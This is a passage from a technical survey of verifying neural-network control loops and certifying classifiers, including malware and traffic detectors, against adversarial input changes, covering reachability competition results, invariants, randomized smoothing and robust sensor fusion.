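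ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid separate control steps by approximating the network with a different linear function in each cell and adding an allowance for the error. Standard reachability tools can then treat the controller as acting continuously. Each linear function is valid only in a limited region, and nobody knows in advance how large it must be. The researchers estimate the size from simulations, calculate the reachable states, and enlarge the region if any state falls outside it.

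Another method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failure states. For each state $x$ and time $t$, it calculates a number $V(x,t)$, the smallest distance to failure along the worst possible future trajectory. States with $V \le 0$ can lead to failure, and the rest are safe until the end of the chosen period. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025), a network verifier bounds the controller's possible commands at each state, and the calculation assumes the worst command within those bounds. This avoids the error that builds up when sets of states are approximated with simple shapes, but solvers usually store $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid for six variables has a trillion points, and a proof must also bound the errors between them.

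### Cruise control for five seconds

The cruise control benchmark in the 2026 competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The car in front starts at 90 to 110 metres and the controlled car at 10 to 11, so the initial gap is 79 to 100 metres. The controlled car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Its required gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel is therefore at most

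$$10 + 1.4 \times 30.2 = 52.28 \text{ metres}$$

at the start, which leaves at least 26.72 metres to spare. The car in front is travelling slightly faster, at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, when it begins to brake at about 2 metres per second squared.

The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the other car and their relative speed, and returns an acceleration command. To cover five seconds, the tool must alternate between analyzing the network and the plant 50 times. It must also bound the motion between control steps, since safety violations can occur there too. The proof succeeds if the smallest possible distance between the cars is larger than the largest possible required distance at every moment.

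All four tools in the competition proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. But the property is weak, because the controlled car would satisfy it even if it ignored the car in front and held its speed. In the least favourable starting state, the car in front slows to about 23 metres per second over five seconds and travels 139 metres, while the controlled car travels 151. The gap shrinks from 79 to about 67 metres, which is still well above the required 52.28.

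A car that never reacts would therefore pass, even though it would violate the required gap after about 6.6 seconds and hit the car in front after about 10. The five-second proof establishes that the network doesn't accelerate too much, since a constant command of 1 metre per second squared would break the rule in the least favourable case. The benchmark is still useful for comparing tools, but a manufacturer would need a longer horizon or an invariant.

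### What the 2026 tools could settle

The competition's four tools differ mainly in how they represent sets. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN by combining its linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth, immrax, propagates boxes and other flat-sided sets. The organizers ran all four tools on the same hardware.

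The table gives Sasaki and colleagues' results on all 12 benchmarks, with times in seconds. "Open" means the tool could not decide, and a dash means they report no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in a box | 4 | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
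| Cart on a spring, reach a goal (two controllers) | 4 | proved, 2.4 and 4.7 | proved, 5.9 and 7.1 | proved, 0.04 each | proved, 0.1 each |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Aircraft climb advisories, fixed pilot choices | 3, plus last advisory | 3 proved, 5 violated, up to 0.2 each | 3 proved, 5 violated, up to 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated, up to 0.02 each |
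| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | open | proved, 67.3 | – | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
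| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | – | open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | open | – | – | open |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | open |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | proved from a smaller starting set, 227.2 | open | – | – |

CROWN-Reach settled all of its cases in ten benchmarks, CORA in nine and JuliaReach in eight. The violations the tools reported are also rigorous results. CORA, for instance, looks for violations by simulation, then repeats any it finds with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. In the double pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller had to meet a tighter limit, so the results don't show that it is worse.

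The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Two tools proved the quadrotor property with 12 variables, but no tool proved the docking property with four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking result to the nonlinear limit on the spacecraft's speed, which depends on its distance from the target. In CORA's analysis, the simulated trajectories looked stable while the enclosure grew uncontrollably. The cart-pole is probably difficult because its control period is only 0.02 seconds, which means 500 steps in ten seconds.

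Verification time depends partly on how a tool splits the starting set and how it represents sets. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after its developers cut the range of six starting variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which reduced the starting set to one trillionth of its original volume.

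Changing how a controller is trained can speed up verification more than using a better tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size for the same task, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on whole sets of states so that its commands vary less within each set. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first.

The immrax result for the pendulum concerns a different system from the other tools' results, so they do not contradict each other. The other tools analyzed a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, while immrax analyzed one that updates continuously. With continuous updates, the pendulum enters the safe range too late. On attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax but the accompanying text reports a proof, so the entry supports neither conclusion.

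All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

Much of the success of network verifiers comes from branch-and-bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies it to an entire control loop. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, treats all the control steps as one calculation and replaces the nonlinear parts of the plant's equations with linear bounds. It can then propagate bounds through the network and the plant together. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a neuron or a state variable, including at intermediate steps.

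CLIPPER was tested on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. The specification holds in eight of these cases, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | open |
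| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | open | open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | open | open |

Akinwande and colleagues describe CLIPPER as solving ten of the 12 cases, but four of the cases are systems that violate their specifications, and for these it only calculated reachable sets. CLIPPER's advantage on cruise control may also be exaggerated, because CORA crashed with its usual settings and they had to run it with coarser ones. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation cases, probably because these vehicles turn and CLIPPER stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit rotated sets loosely (the wrapping effect).

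CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on any of these benchmarks. Most of the error came from the plant, and on the unicycle only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were uncertain in the first pass. For controllers this small, better handling of the physics would therefore help more than a better network verifier. With 96 pieces, splitting states in the middle of the run also made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

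The conversion to discrete time changed some of the answers. It replaces the continuous motion with

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))\,\Delta t$$

which assumes that the rate of change $f$ stays constant for a whole step of length $\Delta t$. The single pendulum and both controllers that steer the cart to a goal fail in this version, although several tools proved all three in continuous time. The cart may pass through its goal between two steps half a second apart, and the formula also distorts its path. A proof in one version therefore doesn't carry over to the other without a bound on the difference.

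Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system with a simulated camera. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but a simple kinematic argument was enough for 1,105, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. Engineers should check which cases they can settle with physics alone before running a computationally demanding proof about the network.

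### Invariants: proofs without a time limit

An invariant doesn't require following the system through time. For the loop $x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d(k)$ with $|d(k)| \le 0.1$, consider the set of states with $|x| \le 1$. From any state in this set,

$$|x(k+1)| \le 0.9\,|x(k)| + |d(k)| \le 0.9 + 0.1 = 1$$

so the next state is in the set too. The same argument applies to that state, and so on forever. It covers every possible sequence of deviations, including the worst one.

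The set has to be large enough to be invariant. From $x = 0.5$, a deviation of 0.1 leads to 0.55, so $|x| \le 0.5$ is not invariant. In general, $|x| \le r$ is invariant exactly when $0.9r + 0.1 \le r$, which means $r \ge 1$. If the deviations could reach 0.2, $r$ would have to be at least 2. No invariant could then prove that the loop stays within $|x| \le 1.5$, because repeated deviations of 0.2 would drive it past that limit.

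A barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to each state and must meet three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B \le 0$ in the next state too, whatever the permitted disturbance.

In the example, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works for any starting state between −1 and 1 and any unsafe region outside that range. In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition applies to the boundary, where $B(x) = 0$. If $B$ is smooth, it is enough that $B$ is decreasing there along every possible motion, because the system then cannot cross from negative to positive values of $B$.

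A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a rest point. Its value $V(x)$ is zero at the rest point and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step until the system arrives. Without deviations, the example has the Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^2$, because

$$V(0.9x) - V(x) = 0.81x^2 - x^2 = -0.19x^2$$

is negative for every $x$ except zero. With deviations, $x^2$ is certain to fall only while $|x| > 1$, so the proof shows that the state approaches the range −1 to 1 but not that it settles at zero.

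A Lyapunov function $V$ also provides invariants, since a system that enters the set $V(x) \le c$ can't leave it. But the proof that $V$ decreases often holds only within some region. The guarantee then covers the set only if the whole set lies inside that region. Otherwise the system could leave the region while $V$ is still falling, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

Reachability tools can also find invariants. A tool can divide the state space into cells, calculate which cells can be reached from each cell in one control period, and keep adding reachable cells until no new ones appear. The resulting set is invariant. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use this method to reason, without a time limit, about an aircraft on a taxiway.

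### Learning a certificate and checking it

Nobody has a general recipe for finding barrier or Lyapunov functions for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, which isn't a proof. The usual remedy is a loop of proposing, checking and repairing:

1. Train a candidate function, and often the controller with it, on a sample of states.
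2. Ask a verifier whether any state in the region violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the sample and train again.
4. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is a valid certificate.

Training can use any method, because the verifier rejects faulty candidates. The soundness of the result depends only on the verifier and the model of the plant.

The repair loop may never finish. Suppose the first candidate for the running example is $|x| \le 0.5$, and the verifier finds that the state can escape to 0.55. If each repair extends the set only far enough to include the latest counterexample, the next counterexamples are 0.595, 0.6355, and so on. The sets grow towards $|x| \le 1$ but never reach it. A repair that overshoots, say to $|x| \le 1.2$, succeeds at once. Practical methods therefore have to generalize from a counterexample instead of just adding it to the set.

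Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes such a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions. The researchers first search quickly for counterexamples and adjust the controller and its Lyapunov function to handle them. They then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the conditions hold across the whole region, including the states the quick search missed.

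They demonstrated the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a path-following vehicle, and a drone that hovers in two dimensions using lidar. A pendulum has two state variables, and a rigid drone moving in a plane has six, three for position and tilt and three for their rates of change. These systems are about as large as those in the reachability competition, but the stability guarantee has no time limit. The researchers say that systems with more dimensions remain a problem, and they have not yet covered disturbances such as gusts of wind. Disturbances matter in the running example, where the function that proved stability no longer does so once $d$ can differ from zero.

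Uncertainty about the state causes similar problems for barrier functions. Lin and colleagues note that there may be no barrier function that tolerates a fixed error in the estimated state if that error is too large. They add that it is difficult with existing methods to construct barrier functions and to ensure that a safe command is always available.

### Random disturbances

An ordinary invariant needs a hard limit on the disturbance. Suppose instead that the disturbance $w$ in $x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k)$ is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Arbitrarily large values are possible, so no bounded set is invariant. The state will almost certainly leave any bounded set eventually, but engineers can still bound the probability that it does so within a given time.

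For this they use a function $V$ that is never negative and is at least 1 on every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is at most

$$V(x_0) + cN$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. Let the states with $|x| \ge 2$ be unsafe, and try $V(x) = x^2/4$. Its expected value after one step is $0.81V(x) + 0.0025$, so $c = 0.0025$ is large enough. Starting from zero, the probability of failure within 50 steps is therefore at most 12.5%.

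That bound is valid but extremely loose. A function that rises more steeply, $V(x) = e^{9.5x^2}$, gives a much better one. Its expected value grows by a factor of at most $1/0.9$ per step, and it equals 1 at the start and $e^{38}$ at the edge of the unsafe region. The probability of failure within 50 steps is then at most

$$\frac{(1/0.9)^{50}}{e^{38}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-15}$$

The two bounds come from different certificates for the same system. Researchers can also train such functions with the loop of proposing and repairing, but the verifier then has to bound an expected value at every state, which is harder than checking a single next state. The second, much smaller bound also depends on the tails of the normal distribution, which engineers can rarely confirm from data. If real gusts are slightly more extreme than the model assumes, the 12.5% bound may still hold, since it uses only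 the mean and variance, but the second may be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Why no tool can settle every loop

No algorithm can decide, for every neural control loop, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this by building networks that run programs with two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. These programs are simple, but they can carry out any computation.

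The loop's state consists of the current line number and the two counters, and one pass through the network executes one instruction. ReLU neurons are enough for this. If $p$ is the current line number, for example, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p-\ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\ell-p)\big)$$

is 1 when $p = \ell$ and 0 for every other whole number, so it can activate the neurons for line $\ell$. The plant only passes the network's output back as its next input. The loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts, and it is a classic result that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and for a single starting state.

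The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. A real controller that stores three 32-bit numbers has finitely many possible states, $2^{96}$ or about $8\times10^{28}$, so a computer could in principle check them all. In practice nobody can check that many, so the theorem is still a fair warning.

Checking only a fixed number of steps avoids the problem. The loop then unrolls into one large network combined with copies of the plant. If the plant is also piecewise linear, an algorithm can check every combination of linear pieces. Schilling and Zimmermann show that for a broad class of plants, checking one step, then two, then three will eventually find any violation that exists. But if the system is safe, the search never ends. For plants with curved dynamics, tools rely on enclosures and may return "unknown" even for a few steps.

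An invariant can prove safety for unlimited time because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every loop. A particular loop may have a simple invariant that can be checked over a single step, as in the example with $|x| \le 1$, but finding it is difficult. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need an invariant too complicated for the chosen type of function, and no general procedure can determine which.

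## Guarantees when an attacker alters the inputs

The loop proofs assumed a limit on the network's error, such as $|d| \le 0.1$. If an attacker can alter what the network sees, that limit must also hold for altered inputs. Withstanding known attacks is only weak evidence that it does. Huang and colleagues note that researchers broke six of nine defences accepted for a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the conference, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards. A certificate covers every alteration in a stated set, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

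### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over randomly altered copies, needs only the network's answers, not its weights, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier. For an image $x$ with colour values between 0 and 1, it has four steps:

1. Make many copies of $x$ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.
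2. Run the classifier on each copy. The most frequent label is the answer.
3. Make a fresh, larger batch of copies and count how often that label appears. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit $p$ on its true probability.
4. If $p$ is above ½, certify the answer within the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The radius $r$ limits the Euclidean length of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

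To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image. The noisy copies now form the same cloud of points, shifted by $\delta$. Let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier labels "stop sign", which contains at least a share $p$ of the original cloud. Nobody knows the shape of $A$, so the proof assumes the worst one. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is a half-space with its flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because the shift then pushes as many copies as possible out of $A$. The share that remains is

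$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above ½ as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A real network rarely has such an unfavourable boundary, so the true radius may be larger.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16. If the attacker spreads a change of this size evenly over the 150,528 inputs of an image classifier such as VGG-16, each value changes by 0.003, which is less than one brightness step. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a change of length $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, which is already outside the radius, so the larger change made by a sticker on a road sign is outside it too.

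Published results are on the same scale. Huang and colleagues cite a smoothed classifier that was correct and certified on 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for alterations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The certified set can be more useful if the noise matches a physical change. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) uses smoothing designed for particular transformations and reports 70.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against any brightness change within ±40%. A 40% change alters every pixel by far more than the Euclidean radius allows, but the guarantee covers only brightness.

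### The ceiling on the radius

The number of samples limits the radius, however good the network is. Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. By the reasoning for failure-free tests, engineers can then claim with 99.9% confidence that

$$p \ge 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8. The certified radius is therefore at most about $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million agreeing copies, or 240 times as many for a radius only 31% larger. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about $2.3\sigma$.

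Engineers can raise $\sigma$ instead, but the noise then hides the object along with the attack. Networks trained only on clean images also do badly on noisy ones, so developers usually train the network on noisy copies. At 100,000 copies per image, a car that takes ten images a second would need a million network runs a second, so certifying every image on board is impractical.

### Between proof and estimate

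A smoothing certificate covers every alteration within the radius, as a formal guarantee does, but it holds only with a chosen confidence, like a statistical guarantee, because $p$ is estimated from samples. Unlike a failure rate from road tests, this confidence holds even for images the attacker picks, because the defender generates the noise.

The attacker can still submit many images, and if each certificate has 99.9% confidence, up to ten of 10,000 may be wrong on average. The random draws must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could build an image whose sampled vote differs from the true majority. Near the edge of the radius, the true majority may be so narrow that a vote over a few thousand copies gives the wrong result or forces an abstention.

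A certificate computed during operation is centred on the image the car receives, which the attacker may already have altered. If the original image lies within the certified radius, the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label. That label is correct only if the classifier was right about the original.

### Malware detectors under byte edits

For programs, Huang and colleagues' RS-Del method replaces the noise with random deletion. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with a probability $\kappa$ such as 99.5%, and takes a vote over the shortened copies.

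Deletion also protects against insertion and substitution. If an attacker substitutes $r$ bytes, a copy loses all of them with probability $\kappa^r$, and is then indistinguishable from a copy of the original file. At worst, every other copy gets the wrong label. If the original label had probability $p$, it keeps at least

$$p - 1 + \kappa^r$$

and the same bound holds for insertions and deletions. The answer is safe while this exceeds ½. Even if every copy agrees, so that $p = 1$, the number of edits can't exceed $\ln 0.5 / \ln \kappa$. That limit is 138 bytes for a deletion rate of 99.5%.

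Huang and colleagues applied RS-Del to MalConv, a popular neural network that reads raw bytes, using two collections of Windows programs: Sleipnir2, from public sources, and VTFeed, from the scanning service VirusTotal. Without smoothing, MalConv classified 98.9% of test files correctly in both collections. The last column of the table gives values of the limit above.

| Test set | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified edits (bytes) | Limit of the method |
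|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

The median radius is at or near the limit in every row, so a better detector would hardly increase it. Only deleting more of each file would, and at 99.9% deletion the error rate on unaltered Sleipnir2 files is already 16.3%. The best-known result, 91% certified accuracy against any 128 byte edits, comes from Sleipnir2. On VTFeed, certifying half as many edits raised the error rate from 1.1% to 13.1%, which few hospitals would accept. Each certificate took about a thousand runs of the detector.

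A lower voting threshold can shift protection towards malicious files. Huang and colleagues raised their median certified radius to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By their formula, that radius requires calling a file malicious when only about 5% of its copies look malicious, which leaves harmless files with a radius of at most 11 bytes. Attackers usually have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious, as Huang and colleagues argue, but an attacker might want the hospital's agent to quarantine the software that runs the patient-record server.

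Real attacks often change a file by more than the certified distance. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside the distance that RS-Del can certify. The median certified radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file, so pasting in one block of harmless code is enough to exceed it. Smoothing still helped beyond the certified distance. Four of the six attacks succeeded least often against the smoothed model, and smoothing reduced the success rate of one attack with no known defence by 20 percentage points. However, this is evidence only about known attacks.

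Huang and colleagues defend the certified radius with a test of YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns written by analysts. In 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of the rules without leaving the radius. But this shows how easily an attacker can evade hand-written patterns, not how many bytes it takes to fool a neural network.

The successor method adapts the deletion rate to the length of the input, since longer texts remain recognizable after heavier deletion. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who lengthens a text also changes its deletion rate. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) solves this by bounding the vote for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius. On four language tasks, none of which involved malware, the median number of texts covered by a certificate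 grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For a text of 300 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that corresponds to roughly five more edits, since each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by about a million.

### Malware as an image

Deterministic verifiers can also certify malware classifiers if the input is a fixed-length list of numbers. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried this on two datasets in *Case Study*. BODMAS describes 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs by 2,381 features each. Malimg contains 9,339 malware files from 25 families, converted to greyscale images by turning bytes into pixels. For the 64-by-64 images, they tested whether the predicted family stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a small amount, such as 2 of 255 brightness steps.

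In a program, one such step can reverse the logic, since on common PC processors the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal". The certified set therefore contains many broken programs but leaves out the simple attack of inserting a byte. Robinette and colleagues ask that perturbations be "meaningful" and point out that a small numerical change to a yes-or-no feature corresponds to nothing in the file. They therefore chose perturbations according to each feature's type and range, which removes some impossible inputs but probably not all.

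VNN-COMP 2026 included a malware benchmark, malbeware, with three networks of 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 150 properties, proving 121 and refuting 29. Even SuperSimple, which never splits cases, settled 149. Ladner and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as largely solved if SuperSimple solves almost all of it.

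The result of 121 out of 150 cases is about verifiers and provides little information about malware. The organizers had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they wrote their report, so the report doesn't specify the data or the permitted changes. The input size is consistent with 64-by-64 images like those from Malimg. Interpreting the result as a certified accuracy of 81% would require knowing the networks' clean accuracy and how the designers chose the cases.

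Confusing two malware families does little harm as long as the detector blocks the file. Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, certifies only the dangerous mistake, malware passing as clean. His classifier gives a file $x$ a score $g(\varphi(x))$, where a positive score means malware, $g$ is a convex network and $\varphi$ is a fixed transformation of the input. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the slope at one point limits how fast the score can drop anywhere. The label can't change within the radius

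$$r = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\lVert\nabla g(\varphi(x))\rVert}$$

where $\nabla g$ is the slope and $L$ limits how much $\varphi$ can stretch distances. This takes one calculation and no sampling, so the certificate is a proof. On Malimg, the combined classifier was 96.5% accurate. However, Malimg contains no harmless programs, so Anderson used artificial ones, and the distance is still measured between images.

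### Traffic classifiers

BARS, a smoothing method for traffic classifiers, adapts the noise to each feature, because packet sizes and gaps have different units. If feature $i$ has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, dividing each feature by its $\sigma_i$ turns the problem back into the one for images, and the certificate covers all changes with

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 < \Phi^{-1}(p)^2$$

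With noise of 100 bytes on a packet's size and 5 milliseconds on a gap, and $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers a change of up to 232 bytes in the size alone or up to 11.6 milliseconds in the gap alone. But an attacker who adds one dummy packet may alter the packet count, the average size and several gaps at once. To apply the certificate to this attack, someone has to show that the combined changes stay inside the certified set.

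This set also wastes part of its coverage on impossible changes, such as sending a packet before its data exist. One-sided noise avoids this. Suppose the defender lengthens every gap by a random amount from an exponential distribution with mean $s$, and the attacker lengthens the gaps by a total of $D$. Exponential noise has no memory, so the part of it beyond any threshold looks like fresh noise. The noisy copies of the attacked flow are therefore distributed exactly like those copies of the original flow in which every random delay exceeds the attacker's, and these make up a share $e^{-D/s}$ of all copies. In the worst case, all the wrong answers, a share $1-p$, are among them. The majority still holds if

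$$D < s\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With $s$ = 10 milliseconds and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 39 milliseconds for the whole flow. An attacker who delays each of 100 packets by one millisecond exceeds it. Separate caps, as in CertTA, make this easier to see than a radius that mixes all the features.

### Policies that act over time

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from each observation. Engineers can certify each choice separately by showing that the policy would take the same action for every permitted alteration of the current observation. If they can do this at every step of a run, and the environment has no randomness, the attacker can't change the run, because the first action stays the same, so the next state does too, and so on.

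This argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate. Suppose engineers certify 499 of 500 steps. At the remaining step, the attacker makes the car accelerate instead of brake, and the car enters a state it never visited in the original run, so none of the later certificates apply. A run with 99.8% of its steps certified can therefore still end in a crash. The certificates' error probabilities also add up. With 500 smoothing certificates at 99.9% confidence each, the guaranteed confidence for the whole run is only 50%, although roughly doubling the number of samples per step restores it to 99.9%.

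An action can be bad even if the attack doesn't change it, and a changed action may do no harm, so Li's thesis treats certifying the action in each state and certifying the cumulative reward as separate problems. The cumulative reward is the total that the policy collects over all steps, for example with one point for each step that a pole stays balanced.

Engineers can bound the reward by searching. At each step, they determine which actions the attacker could force, simulate each one, and continue from every resulting state. The lowest total reward on any branch is a certified lower bound. But if the attacker can force either of two actions at ten steps, there are 1,024 runs to simulate, and at 50 such steps there are about $10^{15}$. The simulator must also return the same result whenever it is given the same state and action.

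Policy smoothing avoids the search by certifying the whole run at once. The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy sees it, and simulates many runs without an attacker to find a lower limit $p$ on the probability of success. Let the attacker change the observation at step $t$ by $\delta_t$, with a budget $B$ for the whole run:

$$\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2 \le B^2$$

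The probability of success under attack is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the same formula as for images, but the proof is harder because the attacker can watch the policy's actions and adapt. With $p = 0.99$, the success rate stays above 90% for $B = \sigma$, but the bound drops to 63% for $B = 2\sigma$. A bound on the success rate also gives a bound on the average reward. If a pole stays up for all 200 steps with probability at least 0.907, the average reward is at least 181 points. For a safety claim, engineers should report the probability instead, because an average of 181 points does not show that the pole could have a 9% chance of falling early.

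A budget for the whole run suits brief attacks better than sustained ones. If the car measures the distance to the obstacle ten times a second for five seconds, and an attacker makes all 50 readings 2 metres too high, the budget has to be $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14 metres. Keeping the success rate above 90% would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 14 metres, and a car that begins braking at an estimated 31 metres could hardly drive with that much noise. If the system is small enough, a reachability proof that allows a 2-metre error at every step is the better choice.

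The guarantee also depends on the simulator and on the starting conditions used to estimate $p$, which the attacker must not be able to choose.

### Sensors that lie

A defender with several sensors can compare their readings. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to the obstacle, and each sensor the attacker hasn't altered is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The car uses the median, the third-smallest reading. If the true distance is 25 metres and the attacker makes two sensors read 45, the readings might be 24.7, 25.1, 25.4, 45 and 45. Their median would be 25.4 and their average about 33.

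The median of the five readings is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ even if two of them are false, whatever their values. The median and the two readings above it can't all be false, so at least one genuine reading is at or above the median. In the same way, at least one is at or below it. The median therefore lies between two genuine readings, which are both accurate to within $\varepsilon$. If three sensors give false readings of 45, the median is 45. No other formula can always do better, because the same data could come from three genuine readings that agree and two false ones.

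Without measurement noise, a system can recover its true state despite any $q$ compromised sensors exactly when the readings that remain after removing any $2q$ sensors still determine the state. If this condition fails, two different states can produce the same readings on all but $2q$ sensors. The attacker can then make half of those $2q$ sensors report the wrong state, and the system cannot tell which half is compromised. If the condition holds, any two explanations of the readings with at most $q$ compromised sensors each must give the same state, because at least $n-2q$ of the $n$ sensors are uncompromised in both, and the readings from those sensors allow only one state.

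For five sensors that measure the same thing, the condition gives $q = 2$. Other sets of five can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. For example, a car whose motion is otherwise known might have three position sensors and two speed sensors. The car can calculate its speed by comparing successive position readings, but it cannot calculate its starting position from speed readings alone. At least one position sensor must therefore remain after any $2q$ sensors are removed, so the car tolerates only one corrupted sensor. A sensor corrupted at any point during the comparison counts as corrupted for the whole period.

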